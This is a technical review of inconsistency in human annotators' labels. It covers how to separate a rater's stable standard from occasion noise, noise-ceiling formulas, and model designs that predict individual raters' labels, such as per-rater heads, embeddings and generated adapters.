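The most consequential claim in *Position* is that removing inconsistent raters flips the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts in PluriHarms. For this analysis, the researchers switched from similar pairs to a different measure. They grouped the requests into themes, such as privacy or self-harm, and calculated for each person and theme

inconsistency = variance of her scores within the theme ÷ average variance of equally many of her scores drawn at random.

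A ratio near 1 means a rater's scores within a theme vary as much as her scores in general. But requests on the same theme can differ in how harmful they are, so a rater who separates mild privacy requests from serious ones will look less consistent than one who gives them all an 80, even if both would repeat every score exactly.

People whose inconsistency was below the median gave harm scores 13.2 points higher on average than the rest. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency is biased toward permissive judgments. The measure may also flag lenient people with stable standards. If so, removing them would discard some of the differences a rater model is supposed to learn.

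The size of the effect is also uncertain. The researchers repeatedly drew five raters for each request and took the majority verdict. Compared with drawing from all raters, drawing only from the more consistent half changed the verdict on 17 requests, and drawing only from the less consistent half changed it on 11. If the dataset has about 150 requests, the 18.6% figure combines both counts, and removing the less consistent half changes about 11% of verdicts.

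### Inattention, noise or a weak preference

Ghafouri and colleagues respond to several other explanations for their results, including that the raters were not paying attention. They reply that the inconsistencies persist among people who pass attention checks and judge clear-cut items consistently, although they attribute some of the 44 conflicts to careless reading.

A more technical objection is that a richer statistical model, with separate noise parameters for each rater, could account for the inconsistency. One reply is that such a model would still place all answers on one scale of noisiness, so it wouldn't distinguish an answer that contains no information about someone's values from one that contains information only under a particular wording.

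Averaging over many raters can cancel random errors but not errors that lean in one direction, although the evidence for such a lean comes from the doubtful theme measure. A model of one rater can't benefit from this averaging, because it learns her standard from her labels alone. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows how common these problems are in real training data or how much they affect the resulting chatbots.

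They also accept that some inconsistent answers reflect weak preferences. If someone chooses reply A over reply B 75% of the time, she probably likes A a little better, and a developer can reasonably train on that. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) includes a small test of this idea. Participants compared pairs of chatbot replies to questions they had once asked ChatGPT, only one of which drew on stored information about them. Ten people came back three days later and judged 75 of the pairs again without seeing their earlier choices.

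They preferred the same reply in 51 of 75 cases (68%). The rate was 73.9% (34 of 46) when they had originally called one reply much better and 58.6% (17 of 29) when they had called it slightly better. Weak preferences would produce this pattern, since close decisions are easier to reverse. However, the 15-point gap has a standard error of about 11 points, so it could be due to chance. About a quarter of the strong preferences didn't reappear after three days, which is more worrying for anyone training a reward model on one person's choices. These people were judging answers to their own questions, in pairs that the researchers had selected for substantial differences.

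### When the standard itself moves

Annotators' standards can drift as they learn a task, get used to the material or change their minds, so a changed answer isn't always noise. In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (Gailit, Muischnek and Sirts, 2025), three raters scored 1,000 texts from 0 for fully objective to 100 for fully subjective. Four months later, two of them scored 250 of the texts again. The correlation between old and new scores was 0.579 for one and 0.419 for the other.

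These correlations are low partly because of how the researchers chose the texts. For 220 of the 250 texts, one rater's original score was more than 50 points from the average of the other two. Across all 250, the original correlations between pairs of raters ranged from −0.24 to 0.15. In the second round, the two returning raters' scores correlated at 0.678, so each agreed more closely with the other than with their own earlier scores.

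Regression to the mean is a more likely explanation for the two raters' closer agreement in the second round than a convergence in their standards. When people rescore the texts on which they happened to disagree most, they usually disagree less. The same two raters had correlated at 0.627 on the full set of 1,000 texts, so the second round mostly brought them back to their usual level. Much of the extreme disagreement was probably occasion noise, so researchers should be careful about treating strong disagreement as a sign of distinct perspectives. The third rater had the most distinctive habits, scoring 391 texts at exactly 0 and 234 at exactly 100, but didn't return, so nobody knows whether those habits would have lasted.

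In an interview afterwards, one rater suggested that reading several subjective texts in a row may have made them look for signs of objectivity in the next one. This kind of shift changes a rater's standard for a few minutes rather than months.

Practice can have a more lasting effect. *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026) had raters identify techniques of social influence in the same texts before and after a period of labeling, and measured how well each person's two sets of labels agreed and how their speed changed. A changed label may be an improvement. If so, a model trained on all of one rater's labels would learn a mixture of the standards they used as a beginner and those they used with experience.

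Even an expert who designed the categories can apply them differently months later. In *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (Shvets, 2026), an expert divided three Sumerian myths into segments and gave each segment one of seven functions, such as "contact" or "disruption". The expert did this three times for each myth, at intervals of five weeks to ten months. Average kappa between the readings ranged from 0.47 to 0.73 for where segments began, but only from 0.17 to 0.29 for their functions.

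The low figures for functions overstate how much the interpretation changed. In two of the myths, the expert labeled much the same functions each time but often started one a step earlier or later. A line-by-line comparison counts every line between the two starting points as a disagreement. Shvets noticed this pattern before designing the test for it, and one reader's labels can't establish how common it is. Still, the pattern shows that someone can keep the same overall interpretation while many individual labels change.

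### Memory and changes of mind

Memory makes people look more consistent than they are, because a rater who recalls her earlier answer may repeat it. Both raters in the Estonian study recognized some of the texts after four months, although they said they had forgotten their scores. A real change of mind makes people look less consistent than they are, because a rater who applies a new standard perfectly will still contradict her old labels.

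Remembering old answers raises a rater's repeat agreement and changing her mind lowers it, so the two effects can cancel out. Suppose rater A would repeat 75% of her yes/no answers if she judged every comment afresh. If she remembers a fifth of her earlier answers and copies them, her repeat agreement rises to 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.75 = 80%. If she has also changed her mind about one in ten of the remaining comments, and so matches her old answers to those only 25% of the time, her repeat agreement falls to 0.2 + 0.8 × (0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.25) = 76%. That is so close to 75% that the team would have no sign of either effect. Any ceiling on a rater model's accuracy that the team calculated from it would be unreliable for the same reason.

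A longer delay between judgments reduces the effect of memory but gives people more time to change their minds. Abercrombie and colleagues found in earlier papers that consistency drops over longer intervals, which could mean that people forgot their answers or that their standards changed.

Repeated judgments also can't show whether raters understood the question the same way. In an example from Ghafouri and colleagues, one person takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean emotionally supportive, yet both could repeat their own labels perfectly.

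A third round of labels can help separate a change of mind from occasion noise. Across the comments where A's first two yes/no answers differ, her third answer should match the first about as often as the second if her standard is fixed and her answers vary only at random. If she has changed her mind, it should match the second more often. The delay before the third round has to be long enough that she isn't just remembering her latest answer.

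## Separating a personal standard from noise

If some people judge the same items more than once, a team can estimate how much personal standards and occasion noise each contribute to the labels across a dataset. The team can't separate the two contributions from a single label.

### Four parts of a label

Suppose raters score comments for toxicity from 0 to 100. A simple model treats each score as a sum of four parts:

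score = item value + leniency + stable pattern + occasion noise.

The item value is the average score a comment would get from all raters over many occasions, say 40 for one sarcastic comment. Rater A scores comments 5 points higher on average than other people, which is her leniency (the term also covers strictness). She scores sarcasm another 25 points higher, which is part of her stable pattern. Her stable score for this comment is therefore 70. She might give it 76 on an irritable day and 66 on a good day.

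Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein divide judgments in much the same way in their book *Noise* (2021). Their "level noise" is the spread in leniency between people. Their "pattern noise" covers differences that depend on the case. In an example that Kejriwal, Santos and colleagues (2024), in *A noise audit of human-labeled benchmarks for machine commonsense reasoning*, quote from the book, some judges are harsher than average but relatively lenient toward white-collar criminals. Wahid, Fuller and Fuentes (2024), in *Precision in the Face of Noise*, give the book's equation as

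system noise² = level noise² + pattern noise²,

and describe occasion noise as a subset of pattern noise. Pattern noise in this sense combines stable pattern with occasion noise, which a rater model has to keep apart.

*Noise*, by Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein, is about judgments that ought to be identical. A defendant's sentence shouldn't depend on which judge hears the case, so the book treats a judge's lasting preferences as noise, along with passing moods. A rater model should learn those preferences, so published estimates of "noise" are easy to misread in this context. Sibony told McKinsey Quarterly that only about a quarter of a performance rating relates to actual performance and the rest is noise. But he counts some managers' greater generosity and each person's idiosyncratic response to another as noise, and someone who knew the manager could predict part of both.

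Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, propose a model that has counterparts to all four parts and adds a term for how ambiguous an item is. They also distinguish what a rater believes from how reliably she expresses it. In one example, two raters consider sarcasm offensive, but one regularly misses it. In repeated labels, this failure would look like a personal standard, as a misread instruction would. Researchers therefore need other evidence to find it, such as raters' reviews of their own answers.

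Simpler models leave out some of the four parts. *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels* (2021) contrasts an objective model, which treats labels as noisy judgments, with a subjective model, which treats every label as a valid judgment free from noise. The objective model omits leniency and stable pattern. The subjective model omits occasion noise, so it can't be right for any task on which people contradict themselves.

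### What one label per person can't show

If the four parts are independent, their variances add up to the variance of the scores. The table splits that total in invented but plausible proportions. The last column gives the share of the variance that a perfect model could explain from the part in that row and all the parts above it.

| Part | Share of variance | Name in *Noise* | Best explained variance |
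|---|---|---|---|
| Item value | 0.50 | not noise | 0.50 |
| Leniency | 0.10 | level noise | 0.60 |
| Stable pattern | 0.15 | pattern noise | 0.75 |
| Occasion noise | 0.25 | pattern noise | 0.75, because no model can predict it |

A model that ignores who gave each label can explain at most 0.50. Adding one number per rater for leniency raises the limit to 0.60. Anything else a model could learn about individual raters is in the 0.15 for stable pattern, which is smaller than the share for occasion noise.

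A team with repeated labels can recover these shares by comparing pairs of scores. Two scores from the same person for the same item differ only because of occasion noise, so half their average squared difference gives 0.25 for occasion noise. For scores from two different people on the same item, the same calculation gives 0.50, which is the sum of leniency, stable pattern and occasion noise. The variance of people's average scores over many randomly assigned items gives 0.10 for leniency. Subtracting 0.10 and 0.25 from 0.50 leaves 0.15 for stable pattern.

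Without repeated ratings, the team can only calculate that stable pattern and occasion noise together make up 0.40. If A gives a sarcastic comment 76 when the item value and her leniency predict 45, the extra 31 points could come from a lasting dislike of sarcasm, a bad day or both. More raters don't help, because each new person adds a new stable pattern and new occasion noise. Kejriwal and colleagues had this problem with labels for tests of common sense, such as whether "He drinks milk" is plausible. They assumed at most one label per person and item, and acknowledge that occasion noise is hard to separate from what is left over.

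They also calculated one version of pattern noise as the spread of the items' average labels, but that spread measures item value. They note that this version would be about 0.49 for a dataset of 60 plausible and 40 implausible sentences even if everyone agreed on every label. Anyone comparing published figures for pattern noise should therefore check the formula.

Even without repeats, a rater model's success on new labels gives a lower bound on the stable part of the variance. The occasion noise in a new label is unrelated to the training data, so no model can predict it. If a model explains 0.68 of the variance in new labels, at least 0.68 of the variance is stable. Item value and leniency, which the team can estimate without repeats, account for 0.60, so at least 0.08 must be stable pattern. The true share could be larger, because the model may have too few labels per person or miss the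 feature that A is reacting to. For the same reasons, a model's failure to predict individual differences doesn't show that none exist.

This argument holds only if the noise in the new labels is independent of the noise in the training labels. If A labeled everything in one irritable afternoon, her mood would have raised her scores in both the training and test data, and the test would mistake her mood for a personal standard. Testing on labels from a different day avoids this problem. A close fit to the training labels doesn't show whether the model has learned her standard, since a flexible model can memorize noise.

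### The noise ceiling for yes/no labels

With yes/no labels, a person's usual answer to an item is the one she would give most often if she judged it again and again. A slip is any label that differs from it. Suppose every label has the same probability s of being a slip, and a slip on one occasion makes a slip on another neither more nor less likely. Two labels from the same person for the same item then agree if neither is a slip or if both are, so repeat agreement r is

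r = (1 − s)² + s², which gives s = (1 − √(2r − 1)) / 2.

For a repeat agreement of 75%, the slip rate s is 0.146. A model that always predicted the person's usual answer would match 85.4% of her labels, and no model could do better. This noise ceiling is higher than the repeat agreement because a slip in either of two labels can make them disagree, while the model's prediction contains no slips. *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance* (Richie, Grover and Tsui, 2022) uses simulations to argue a similar point about agreement between different raters.

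The ceiling is lower if slips are concentrated in certain items. Suppose a person always gives the same answer to half the items and answers the other half at random. She repeats all her answers on the first half and 50% on the second, so her repeat agreement is again 75%. But the best possible model would match all her labels on the first half and 50% on the second, or 75% overall. These two cases are the extremes, so a repeat agreement of 75% implies a ceiling between 75% and 85.4%, however the slips are distributed.

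The retest by Abercrombie and colleagues gives a rough idea of where real data fall. Repeat agreement varied between their items with a standard deviation of about 12 percentage points. If half the items had a repeat agreement of 63% and the other half 87%, which would give that standard deviation, the ceiling would be 84.3%. The ceiling would be lower if some people had firm views on an item while others guessed, because an average over raters hides these differences.

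More labels per item from the same person would help distinguish the two cases. If a team asks the person to label each item three times and keeps the answer given at least twice, evenly spread slips partly cancel out, and the ceiling rises from 85.4% to 94.2%. If the person answers half the items at random, the ceiling stays at 75%.

The assumption that slips are independent between occasions is harder to check. For the rater in the earlier example who copies a fifth of her answers from memory, the formula would give a ceiling of 88.7% instead of 85.4%, although copying doesn't make her first labels more predictable. A change of mind between occasions would lower the calculated ceiling.

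If half of all labels are "toxic", a repeat agreement of 75% corresponds to a stable share of only 0.50 in the variance table, not 0.75, because two unrelated labels would agree half the time. On scales with more than two options, counting every change as an error exaggerates the noise. In *Accuracy and reliability of forensic handwriting comparisons*, examiners repeated their first conclusion 68% of the time, but 92% of their second conclusions were within one category of the first.

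### The Disagreement Deconvolution

In *The Disagreement Deconvolution*, Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021) use the slip formula to estimate how people would label an item if they always gave their usual answer. They wanted to know how many people would agree with a classifier's decisions, without counting slips as disagreement.

The method starts with repeated labels. People contradict themselves more often on contested items, so Gordon and colleagues group items by how much raters disagree about them and calculate a slip probability for each group. They then correct each item's soft label. Some of the observed "toxic" labels come from people who usually say "toxic", and others are slips by people who usually say "not toxic". With two options, this means that

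share who usually say "toxic" = (observed share − s) / (1 − 2s).

Suppose six of ten raters call a comment toxic. In Gordon and colleagues' example data, raters contradicted themselves on 29.1% of repeat ratings for comments like this, so s is 0.176. The formula raises the share of "toxic" labels from 0.60 to about 0.65. Finally, the method draws new test labels from the corrected shares and scores the classifier against them.

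The correction applies to each item's shares, so it doesn't identify which rater holds which opinion. With s at 0.146, it would turn the 0.4 for the sarcastic comments in the opening example into about 0.36, whether the same two people objected every time or the pair changed. If dissenting labels are rarer than the slip probability, the method treats them all as slips, which could erase the opinion of a lone dissenter with a perfectly stable standard.

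Gordon and colleagues applied the method to five datasets. The largest contains 1.8 million online comments labeled for toxicity, with 100,696 repeated labels. They tested a hypothetical classifier that always predicts each item's majority label and would therefore get a perfect score under the usual evaluation. The table shows its scores against all the individual labels and its scores after the correction. ROC AUC is the probability that a classifier ranks a random toxic comment above a random non-toxic one, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

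| Task | Score against all labels | Score after removing estimated slips | Source of slip estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments (ROC AUC) | 0.697 | 0.734 | repeated labels |
| Adult content on web pages (accuracy) | 79.1% | 79.5% | repeated labels |
| Credibility of articles (accuracy) | 49.1% | 62.6% | prediction |
| Meaning of a word in context (accuracy) | 98.7% | 99.7% | prediction |
| Objects in images (accuracy) | 90.1% | 91.1% | prediction |

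The paper's best-known result is that performance on toxicity falls from a ROC AUC of 0.95 to 0.73, but these scores belong to different classifiers. The best published model scored 0.95 against majority labels, while 0.73 is the corrected score of the imaginary classifier. A fairer comparison uses a model that Gordon and colleagues trained themselves, whose score fell from 0.973 to 0.726.

The small difference between the two score columns for toxicity matters more for the question of personal standards. The imaginary classifier lost 0.303 when every rater's label counted, and removing the estimated slips recovered only 0.037 of that. This suggests that most of the disagreement came from people who would have given the same answer again.

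However, the method probably overstates how much disagreement is stable. It assumes that all labels in a group of items have the same slip probability, which, by the ceiling calculation, gives the lowest slip rate consistent with the observed repeat agreement. Gordon and colleagues warn that uneven repeat rates can cause problems. Many repeated labels in crowdsourced data are also attention checks within one short work session, when raters may remember their earlier answers.

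Gordon and colleagues tested the correction on 2,662 cases in which someone had labeled the same comment at least three times. They treated the person's most frequent answer as their usual one, and compared scores based on these usual answers with scores based on one randomly chosen label per person. The correction closed 27.4% of the gap between the two for accuracy and 35.5% for ROC AUC, so most of the gap remained.

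For datasets without repeated labels, Gordon and colleagues estimate the slip probability by predicting each person's labels from those of people who answer similarly. They use singular value decomposition, a technique common in recommender systems, and count its errors as slips. But the errors also include any stable patterns the technique misses. Its error rate on new toxicity labels was 22.2%, while repeated labels gave a slip rate of 12.2%. They therefore use its error rate on the training labels, which was closer at 16.3%. Even then, the estimate for adult content was 22.6%, compared with 5.4% from repeated labels. If the lower figure is right, about three-quarters of what the technique counted as noise came from stable patterns in how people label.

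### A case study with four raters

Chew and colleagues tested their model on VariErr, a dataset in which four raters labeled 500 pairs of sentences for entailment (whether one sentence follows from the other) and explained each label. Two months later, the same raters reviewed everyone's labels and explanations, including their own, and marked whether each one made sense. They did not relabel the pairs, so the review shows whether raters still accepted their earlier labels but not whether they would have chosen them again.

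The researchers used these reviews to define error in two ways. Under shared truth, the correct label for an item is the one with the most approved explanations, and any other label is an error. Under individual truth, a label is an error only if the annotator later rejected her own explanation for it. A third analysis, the diagnostic, models whether one person accepts another's label. The table gives the variance from each source on the models' log-odds scale.

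| Source | Shared truth: label is an error | Individual truth: rater rejects own label | Diagnostic: reviewer accepts label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item | 0.55 | 0.00 | 0.94 |
| Person who gave the label | 0.09 | 1.41 | 0.02 |
| Reviewer | | same person | 1.16 |
| Pair of labeler and reviewer | | | 0.23 |
| Method of scoring errors | 0.05 | | |

Under shared truth, errors depend mostly on the item. Ambiguous items had about nine times the odds of an error, but Chew and colleagues called an item ambiguous if reviewers had accepted more than one label for it. The same reviews define the errors, so a strong relationship is unsurprising. The model also includes a small variance between two "trials", which Chew and colleagues present as evidence of situational noise. These trials are two ways of scoring the same label, one of which takes the review of the explanation into account, so they can't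 show how a person's labels vary between occasions.

Under individual truth, rejection rates vary little between items but widely between people. The model implies that a typical rater rejected about 7% of her own labels, while a rater one standard deviation above that would reject 21% and one standard deviation below, 2%. Raters had lower odds of rejecting their own labels on ambiguous items, where others might disagree. Chew and colleagues take this as a sign that people's interpretations were coherent from their own point of view.

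The large differences between people probably came mainly from how strict each of the four was as a reviewer. In the diagnostic, where everyone reviewed everyone's labels, results varied greatly with who was reviewing (1.16) but hardly at all with who had given the label (0.02). Strictness would also affect how often people rejected their own labels. In the four-part model, this is closer to leniency than to a stable pattern.

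In Chew and colleagues' diagnostic, the item variance should be much larger than the others if raters share one truth. If raters have individual truths, the variances for labelers and for pairs should both be much larger than the item variance. Both were well below the item variance of 0.94. Chew and colleagues nevertheless conclude that individual truth describes the task better, citing the differences between reviewers and the pairs that consistently accepted or rejected each other's labels. A mixture of difficult items and strict or lenient reviewers fits the numbers at least as well.

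The pair variance is the strongest evidence for differences in interpretation, but it has other possible causes. In four of the 16 pairs, a person reviewed her own labels, and people may find their own reasoning more convincing than other people's. Chew and colleagues mention that two raters might agree because they have similar expertise or use the same shortcut, such as relying on words the sentences share. They describe their result as evidence toward differing interpretations rather than proof.

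Four reviewers are also too few to estimate how much reviewers in general differ. Even if the four were chosen at random and their strictness were known exactly, a 95% interval for the population variance would run from about a third of the sample variance to 14 times it. For a sample variance of 1.16, that is roughly 0.4 to 16, so the study can't establish whether reviewers usually account for more variance than items. Having 500 items doesn't solve this, because they add information about the same four reviewers. The diagnostic also has no term for how a particular reviewer responds to a particular item, so it doesn't measure the stable pattern that a rater model would need to learn.

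## Models trained with parameters for each rater

A rater model has to combine what everyone's labels reveal about an item with what one person's labels reveal about that person. Many rater models do this by sharing most of their parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, across all raters and reserving some for each rater. The reserved parameters range from a single number in the simplest model to a complete copy of a language model in the most complex.

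### One number for leniency

The simplest model predicts a score for the item and adds an offset for the rater:

predicted score = f(x) + bⱼ.

f(x) is the shared prediction for text x, and bⱼ is the leniency of rater j. The sarcastic comment has an item value of 40 and rater A has an offset of 5, so the prediction is 45. For yes/no labels, the same sum gives the log-odds of "toxic", log(p / (1 − p)), from which the model calculates the probability p.

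A's average departure from the shared predictions is an estimate of her leniency, but a few odd labels can distort it. The usual remedy is to penalize large offsets in the loss, the quantity that training makes as small as possible:

loss = Σ (actual score − f(x) − bⱼ)² + λ Σ bⱼ².

The first sum runs over all labels and the second over all raters. If f(x) is already known, the best offset for a rater with n labels is

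bⱼ = n / (n + λ) × (rater j's average departure).

The fraction moves every rater's estimated leniency toward zero, the value for an average rater. This effect, which statisticians call shrinkage, is strongest for raters with few labels. The best λ is the remaining variance divided by the variance between raters. In the invented example of variance shares, leniency accounts for 0.10, and stable pattern and occasion noise together account for 0.40, so λ is 4. Stable pattern counts as noise here because a person's reactions to different kinds of item partly cancel out over a random selection. With 20 labels, the rater's own average gets a weight of 20/(20 + 4), or 0.83. If A's labels average 6 points above the shared predictions, the model sets her leniency to 5. The weight would be 0.56 with five labels and 0.98 with 200.

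Twenty labels are enough for a reasonable estimate of a rater's leniency, but an offset can't represent a stable pattern like A's harsher ratings of sarcasm. It raises all of A's predictions by 5 points and misses the further 25 she adds for sarcasm. A model with only an offset for each rater also ranks the comments in the same order for everyone, so it can't predict that A finds a sarcastic comment worse than a mild insult while C finds the insult worse.

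### A separate output for each rater

A rater's parameters have to interact with the content of the item to represent a stable pattern. Most models of this kind start with an encoder, a pretrained language model such as BERT that turns a text into a list of 768 numbers. An output layer then weights those numbers to produce a prediction. Mostafazadeh Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021) compared three ways of giving each rater her own weights in *Dealing with Disagreements*.

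Their ensemble trains a separate copy of BERT on each rater's labels. It can express almost any pattern, but each copy learns from one person's labels alone. The other two designs share one encoder, so that every label helps it to represent texts, and give each rater an output of her own, called a head:

P(rater j answers "toxic") = σ(wⱼ · h(x) + bⱼ).

The encoder's list for the text is h(x), the head's 768 weights are wⱼ, and σ turns log-odds into a probability. If some combination of the 768 numbers distinguishes sarcasm, A's weights can raise the predictions for sarcastic comments only. The loss is

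loss = −Σ log P(the label that rater j gave to text x),

summed over the labels that exist, so empty cells in the table have no effect. This is the cross-entropy loss, which is small when the model gives high probability to the labels people actually chose.

The two shared designs differ little. The multi-label version predicts all the raters' answers as one list, while the multi-task version treats each rater as a separate task with its own layer. For yes/no labels, both can make the same predictions.

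Mostafazadeh Davani and her colleagues tested all three on the Gab Hate Corpus, a set of 27,665 social media posts that 18 raters labeled for hate speech. Each rater labeled about 4,800 posts. The table gives F1 scores, which run from 0 to 100 and combine the share of a model's "hateful" predictions that are right with the share of hateful posts it finds.

| Model | F1 on majority labels | F1 on individual labels | Training time in minutes |
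|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on majority labels | 57.3 | not reported | 20.5 |
| Ensemble | 53.5 | 60.9 | 158.4 |
| Multi-label | 56.9 | 60.7 | 22.8 |
| Multi-task | 59.5 | 63.2 | 22.3 |

The multi-task design performed best with little extra computation and became the standard comparison for later rater models. Its lead over the multi-label design probably comes from details of training, since the two designs can represent the same functions. A more serious problem is that the first row is missing a score, so the experiment can't show that heads predict individual raters better than a model that ignores who is judging. The spread of the heads' predictions tracked how much raters disagreed about a post, but a model that Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues trained to predict disagreement directly did about as well.

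The second dataset, GoEmotions, showed a weakness of using a separate head for each rater. Its 82 raters marked emotions in Reddit comments, and positive labels were so rare, from 1.6% for fear to 4.0% for joy, that some heads had none to learn from. The multi-task model beat the majority-trained model on two of six emotions, and on four of six after the researchers kept only the 53 raters with more than 1,000 labels. Those four leads were all under one point, well within the variation between training runs.

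Two years later, *iLab at SemEval-2023 Task 11 Le-Wi-Di* (Vitsakis, Parekh and colleagues, 2023) described a multi-task model entered in an earlier edition of the LeWiDi competition. It did worse than BERT with a single output on all four datasets, including one that should have suited it well, in which the same three raters had judged all 943 Arabic tweets for sexism. The raters described themselves as a moderate woman, a liberal woman and a conservative man. On this dataset, the multi-task model's F1 was 0.58, against 0.78 for the single-output model. Vitsakis and colleagues suspect that 657 training tweets were too few and that the raters' conflicting labels pulled the shared encoder in different directions. Adding a hidden layer improved the multi-task model's results.

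However, the competition scored majority and soft labels, so this result shows only that the heads' answers combined badly. Sarumi, Neuendorf and colleagues (2024) scored individual labels on the same tweets in *Corpus Considerations for Annotator Modeling and Scaling*. The heads reached an F1 of 56.6, while a model that saw only the text reached 61.7 and their best rater model reached 62.5. Modeling the three raters individually was thus barely more accurate than treating them as one group, even though they had declared political differences and had each given hundreds of labels. There may have been too few tweets, or the raters' political differences may have affected their labels less consistently than one would expect.

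### Rater embeddings

An alternative to heads is to represent each rater by an embedding, a learned list of numbers, and let one shared output layer handle everybody. Mokhberian, Marmarelis and colleagues (2023), in *Capturing Perspectives of Crowdsourced Annotators in Subjective Learning Tasks*, call their version AART, for Annotator Aware Representations for Texts. It adds the text's list and the rater's list together:

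g(x, j) = e(x) + f(j).

The output layer turns the sum into a prediction. The loss has three parts:

loss = cross-entropy + λ Σ ‖f(j)‖ + α Σ contrastive loss.

The second part penalizes long embeddings, which is shrinkage again. The third compares raters who judged the same text. It rewards the model for placing rater j close to a rater k who gave the same label and far from those who gave a different one. If the closeness of two raters is exp(−‖f(j) − f(k)‖² / τ), with τ a constant, the contrastive loss for j and k is

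−log [ closeness to k / (closeness to k + total closeness to the raters who disagreed with j) ].

Adding the two lists severely limits what AART can express. If the output layer is linear, as the paper's description suggests, the log-odds are

w · (e(x) + f(j)) = w · e(x) + w · f(j),

apart from a constant. The last term is a single number that doesn't depend on the text. For yes/no labels, a rater's 768 numbers therefore amount to a leniency offset. AART could learn that A is strict but not that she is strict about sarcasm.

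Even so, AART did well. The table compares it with a model trained on majority labels and with multi-task heads. Rows marked "average" give each rater equal weight, and rows marked "pooled" give each label equal weight.

| Dataset | Raters | Labels per rater | F1 | Majority model | Heads | AART |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive tweets | 819 | 60 | average | 66.8 | 61.9 | 69.7 |
| | | | pooled | 72.0 | 74.2 | 77.4 |
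| Irony | 74 | 192 | average | 58.6 | 57.3 | 59.7 |
| | | | pooled | 60.2 | 66.8 | 66.2 |
| Toxic tweets | 334 | 35 | average | 68.6 | 66.6 | 71.1 |
| | | | pooled | 72.0 | 77.7 | 80.0 |

Heads beat the majority model on pooled labels in every dataset but did worse for the average rater, so they improved predictions for the raters with many labels and worsened them for the rest. On the offensive tweets, their accuracy was 14 percentage points lower for the quarter of raters with the fewest labels than for the others, while AART's gap was 6 points. Heads matched AART only on the irony data, where raters had the most labels. If AART can represent only leniency, its lead on the other datasets suggests that leniency was most of what these models could learn about individuals from a few dozen labels.

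Mokhberian and colleagues also added artificial raters, half of whom always gave the majority label and half of whom always gave a different one. The two groups' embeddings were clearly separated, which shows that the embeddings reflect agreement with the majority. But an offset still couldn't predict the labels of the raters who always disagreed with the majority, because it can't reverse the order of the items. The researchers acknowledge that they don't distinguish noisy labels from real disagreement.

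Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *You Are What You Annotate*, feed information about the rater into the encoder together with the text, so the two can interact. They use two kinds of embedding. The annotator embedding Eₐ is a learned list for each rater. The annotation embedding Eₙ starts from a learned list for each possible label, and averages the lists for the labels that the rater gave to other items. The model adds both to the list for a marker that precedes the text, which BERT uses for classification:

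E = E(marker) + αₙEₙ + αₐEₐ.

Each weight depends on both the text and the rater. For the annotator embedding, it is

αₐ = (WₛEₛ) · (WₐEₐ),

where Eₛ is the average of the embeddings of the words in the text, and the matrices Wₛ and Wₐ are shared by all raters. A's embedding can thus count heavily for sarcasm and hardly at all for plain insults. The loss is the usual cross-entropy on individual labels.

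An annotation embedding depends only on how often a rater gave each label. If A and C both called 40% of comments toxic, they have the same annotation embedding, even if they chose completely different comments. In the sentiment dataset, 1,481 raters gave about 41 labels each on a five-point scale. BERT correctly predicted 47.1% of these labels from the text alone, 62.9% with annotation embeddings, 60.2% with annotator embeddings and 64.6% with both, so knowing how often each rater gave each label was enough for most of the gain.

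In another dataset, annotators chose which of two texts was funnier, a comparison to which leniency hardly applies. Annotator embeddings raised accuracy from 54.3% to 58.2%, which is better evidence of personal taste, although some people may have chosen "tie" more often. Using both embeddings lowered accuracy to 53.9%, so more information about the rater doesn't always help.

How the model receives the rater's identity also matters. When Deng and colleagues added the rater's ID number to the start of each sentiment text as ordinary text, accuracy fell to 39.2%. BERT probably split the numbers into digits, which would make raters 857 and 858 look alike. Sarumi and colleagues instead added a new word to the encoder's vocabulary for each rater, with its own embedding. This method predicted individual labels better than heads on all seven of their datasets, though the heads used a different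 encoder. The benefit depended most on the number of labels per rater and usually leveled off after a couple of hundred labels. The recommender model used in jury learning also learns an embedding for each rater.

### Adapters generated for each rater

A still richer model changes the encoder itself for each rater. A LoRA adapter does this cheaply by leaving a weight matrix W as it is and adding the product of two thin matrices:

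W′ = W + UV.

With a rank of 2, U has two columns and V has two rows, so adjusting a 768 × 768 matrix takes 3,072 numbers instead of 589,824. But if every rater has a separate adapter, each one is still trained on only that rater's labels, as in the ensemble.

Ignatev, Paperno and Poesio (2025), in *Hypernetworks for Perspectivist Adaptation*, generate the adapters with a hypernetwork, a network that produces the weights of another network. It receives an embedding of the rater and an embedding of the layer, and returns the adapter:

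U(j, l), V(j, l) = H(rater j, layer l).

Training updates only the hypernetwork, based on the difference between the adapted model's predictions and the rater's labels. Raters with similar embeddings receive similar adapters, so this design also lets one rater's labels inform predictions for similar raters. It has about 5.6 million trainable parameters, compared with about 125 million each for AART and Deng and colleagues' model, which also retrain the encoder.

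The average rater's F1 was 70.2 on the offensive tweets and 73.8 on the toxic tweets, both a little above AART's scores. On irony it was only 53.2, below AART's 59.7 and even the majority model's 58.6. Ignatev and colleagues took AART's scores from its paper instead of rerunning the model. They also appear to have swapped the rater counts for the two tweet datasets. On a small set of tweets about Brexit with six raters, separate adapters did no better than generated ones.

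On irony, the adapters predicted how much raters disagreed on each item better than AART did (a correlation of 0.28 with the actual disagreement, against 0.20), but they predicted individual raters' labels worse. Soft labels would be enough for predicting the amount of disagreement. The adapters were also sensitive to training settings. With a higher learning rate or less dropout (randomly switching off units to discourage memorization), the model often learned only the most common label and ignored the raters.

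### Parameters for 17,280 raters

The models differ greatly in size on a big crowdsourced dataset. The table shows how many parameters belong to individual raters when there are 17,280 raters. A head for yes/no labels has 769 parameters, one for each of the encoder's 768 output numbers and one for leniency.

| Each rater's own part | Parameters per rater | Parameters for 17,280 raters |
|---|---|---|
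| Leniency offset | 1 | 17,280 |
| Embedding with 32 numbers | 32 | 552,960 |
| AART embedding | 768 | about 13.3 million |
| Output head | 769 | about 13.3 million |
| Separate adapter of rank 2 | about 660,000 | about 11.4 billion |
| Separate language model | about 125 million | about 2.2 trillion |

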